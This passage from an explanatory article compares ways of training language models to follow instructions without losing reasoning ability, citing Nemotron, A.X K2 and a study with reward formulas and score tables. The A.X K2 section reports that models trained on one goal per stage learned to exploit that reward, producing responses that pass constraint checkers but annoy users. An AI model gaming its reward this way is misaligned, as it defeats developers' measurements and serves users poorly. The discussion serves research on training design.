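Their own results suggest that the compromise was avoidable, at least in a small model. They used the same reasoning data to train two 8-billion-parameter models, one for both modes and one only for thinking. After the full training recipe, the combined model reasoned about as well as the thinking-only model and scored higher on IFEval, 90.2 compared with 83.7. They credit SFT examples that answer the same prompt in both modes, and RLHF that divides its prompts equally between the modes.

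### Training several goals together

The South Korean company SK Telecom took the opposite approach to Nvidia's. It used only instruction-following data for RL on its earlier model, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). For the 688-billion-parameter successor, it trained instruction following, human preference and tool use together in every RL stage, and added safety in later stages.

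The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why. When a training stage covered only one ability, the model often learned to exploit that ability's reward and got worse at the others. When every stage covers several goals, a response style that passes the constraint checker but annoys users earns less reward on other prompts. This only partly solves the problem, because a response to a constraint prompt can still be poor if the reward for that prompt checks only the constraints.

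After each stage, the developers looked for the model's weakest skills and changed the data to address them. They combined the rewards with GDPO and used no KL penalty. They left maths and coding out of RL and relied on SFT for both.

Of the eight models SK Telecom compared, the finished model scored highest on AIME 2026 and modestly below the best on IFBench. The approach is therefore workable, but joint training may not be the reason for these scores, because the new model also had better pretraining data than its predecessor and a different SFT recipe.

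Nvidia's experience suggests that the choice between separate and joint training depends on which goals a developer combines. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, mixing science questions, tool use and structured output caused no losses, and scores on IFBench improved. But when the team added other tasks to the long-document training stage, scores on unrelated tests fell.

### Repairing a reasoning model

*Beyond the Trade-off* describes a way to use RL, without help from a stronger model, to improve a reasoning model that already follows instructions poorly. The training data combines about 13,600 instructions with 4,501 maths problems and 1,929 science questions, so that the model continues to train on reasoning.

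The instructions come in five levels, starting with one constraint and adding one more at each level. A model that can't satisfy all five constraints at once can therefore earn some reward on the easier versions and learn from them.

Programs check the constraints that have clear rules. For the rest, such as writing in a certain author's style, the researchers trained a small reward model on pairs that need no human labels. Suppose the language model writes a story about a lighthouse, then writes it again when also asked to sound like Hemingway. The second story is labeled as meeting the constraint, and the first as not meeting it. The first story could sound like Hemingway by accident, but the labels agreed well with human judgements.

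For an instruction with k constraints, the reward is the average over all of them:

Reward = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k) / k

Each r is 1 or 0 if a program can check the constraint. For other constraints, r is the reward model's estimated probability of success. A maths or science answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the distilled models that imitation had left weak at following instructions:

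| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| FollowBench | 41.7 | 49.1 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 60.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| Average of six reasoning and knowledge tests | 52.0 | 52.0 |

Instruction following improved on all three tests, and the average across general tests didn't change. Within that average, scores on both AIME maths tests fell slightly, while the score on a logic test rose. Each AIME score comes from 900 responses, which gives the differences a standard error of up to about 2.3 points, so the drops could be due to chance or to a small loss in maths ability.

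Another model in the study, built on Qwen3-8B, rose from 79.7 to 87.1 on IFEval but fell from 7.6 to 7.1 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality. The reward covers only the constraints and correct answers to maths and science questions, so it doesn't reward good writing unless a constraint asks for it.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The 7-billion-parameter model's IFEval score reached only 67.7 without the five levels and 67.5 without the program checks. A more useful test for this question would be to remove the maths and science problems and see whether the reasoning scores fell. A drop would mean that the mixture had been protecting those scores, while no change would mean that instruction training is harmless by itself in this setting.

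### Changing one ingredient at a time

Developers run comparisons like this, but they often report them in a sentence without scores. The most frustrating example is the first Nemotron-Cascade's test of swapping the order of RLHF and instruction RLVR, because the second Nemotron-Cascade recipe uses the order that was rejected in the first.

To settle that question, a team could take one model after SFT and train copies with the same prompts, rewards and number of steps. One copy would get instruction RLVR before RLHF, another would get them in the reverse order, and a third would get both at once. Another set of copies could add on-policy distillation at the end. Repeating each run several times would show how much the results vary by chance, which matters because many of the reported changes are only 1 to 3 points.

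The tests would also need to cover more than the skills the model is rewarded for. Scores on IFEval and AIME can both rise while the model gives less substantive answers to constrained requests or loses track of instructions in a long conversation.
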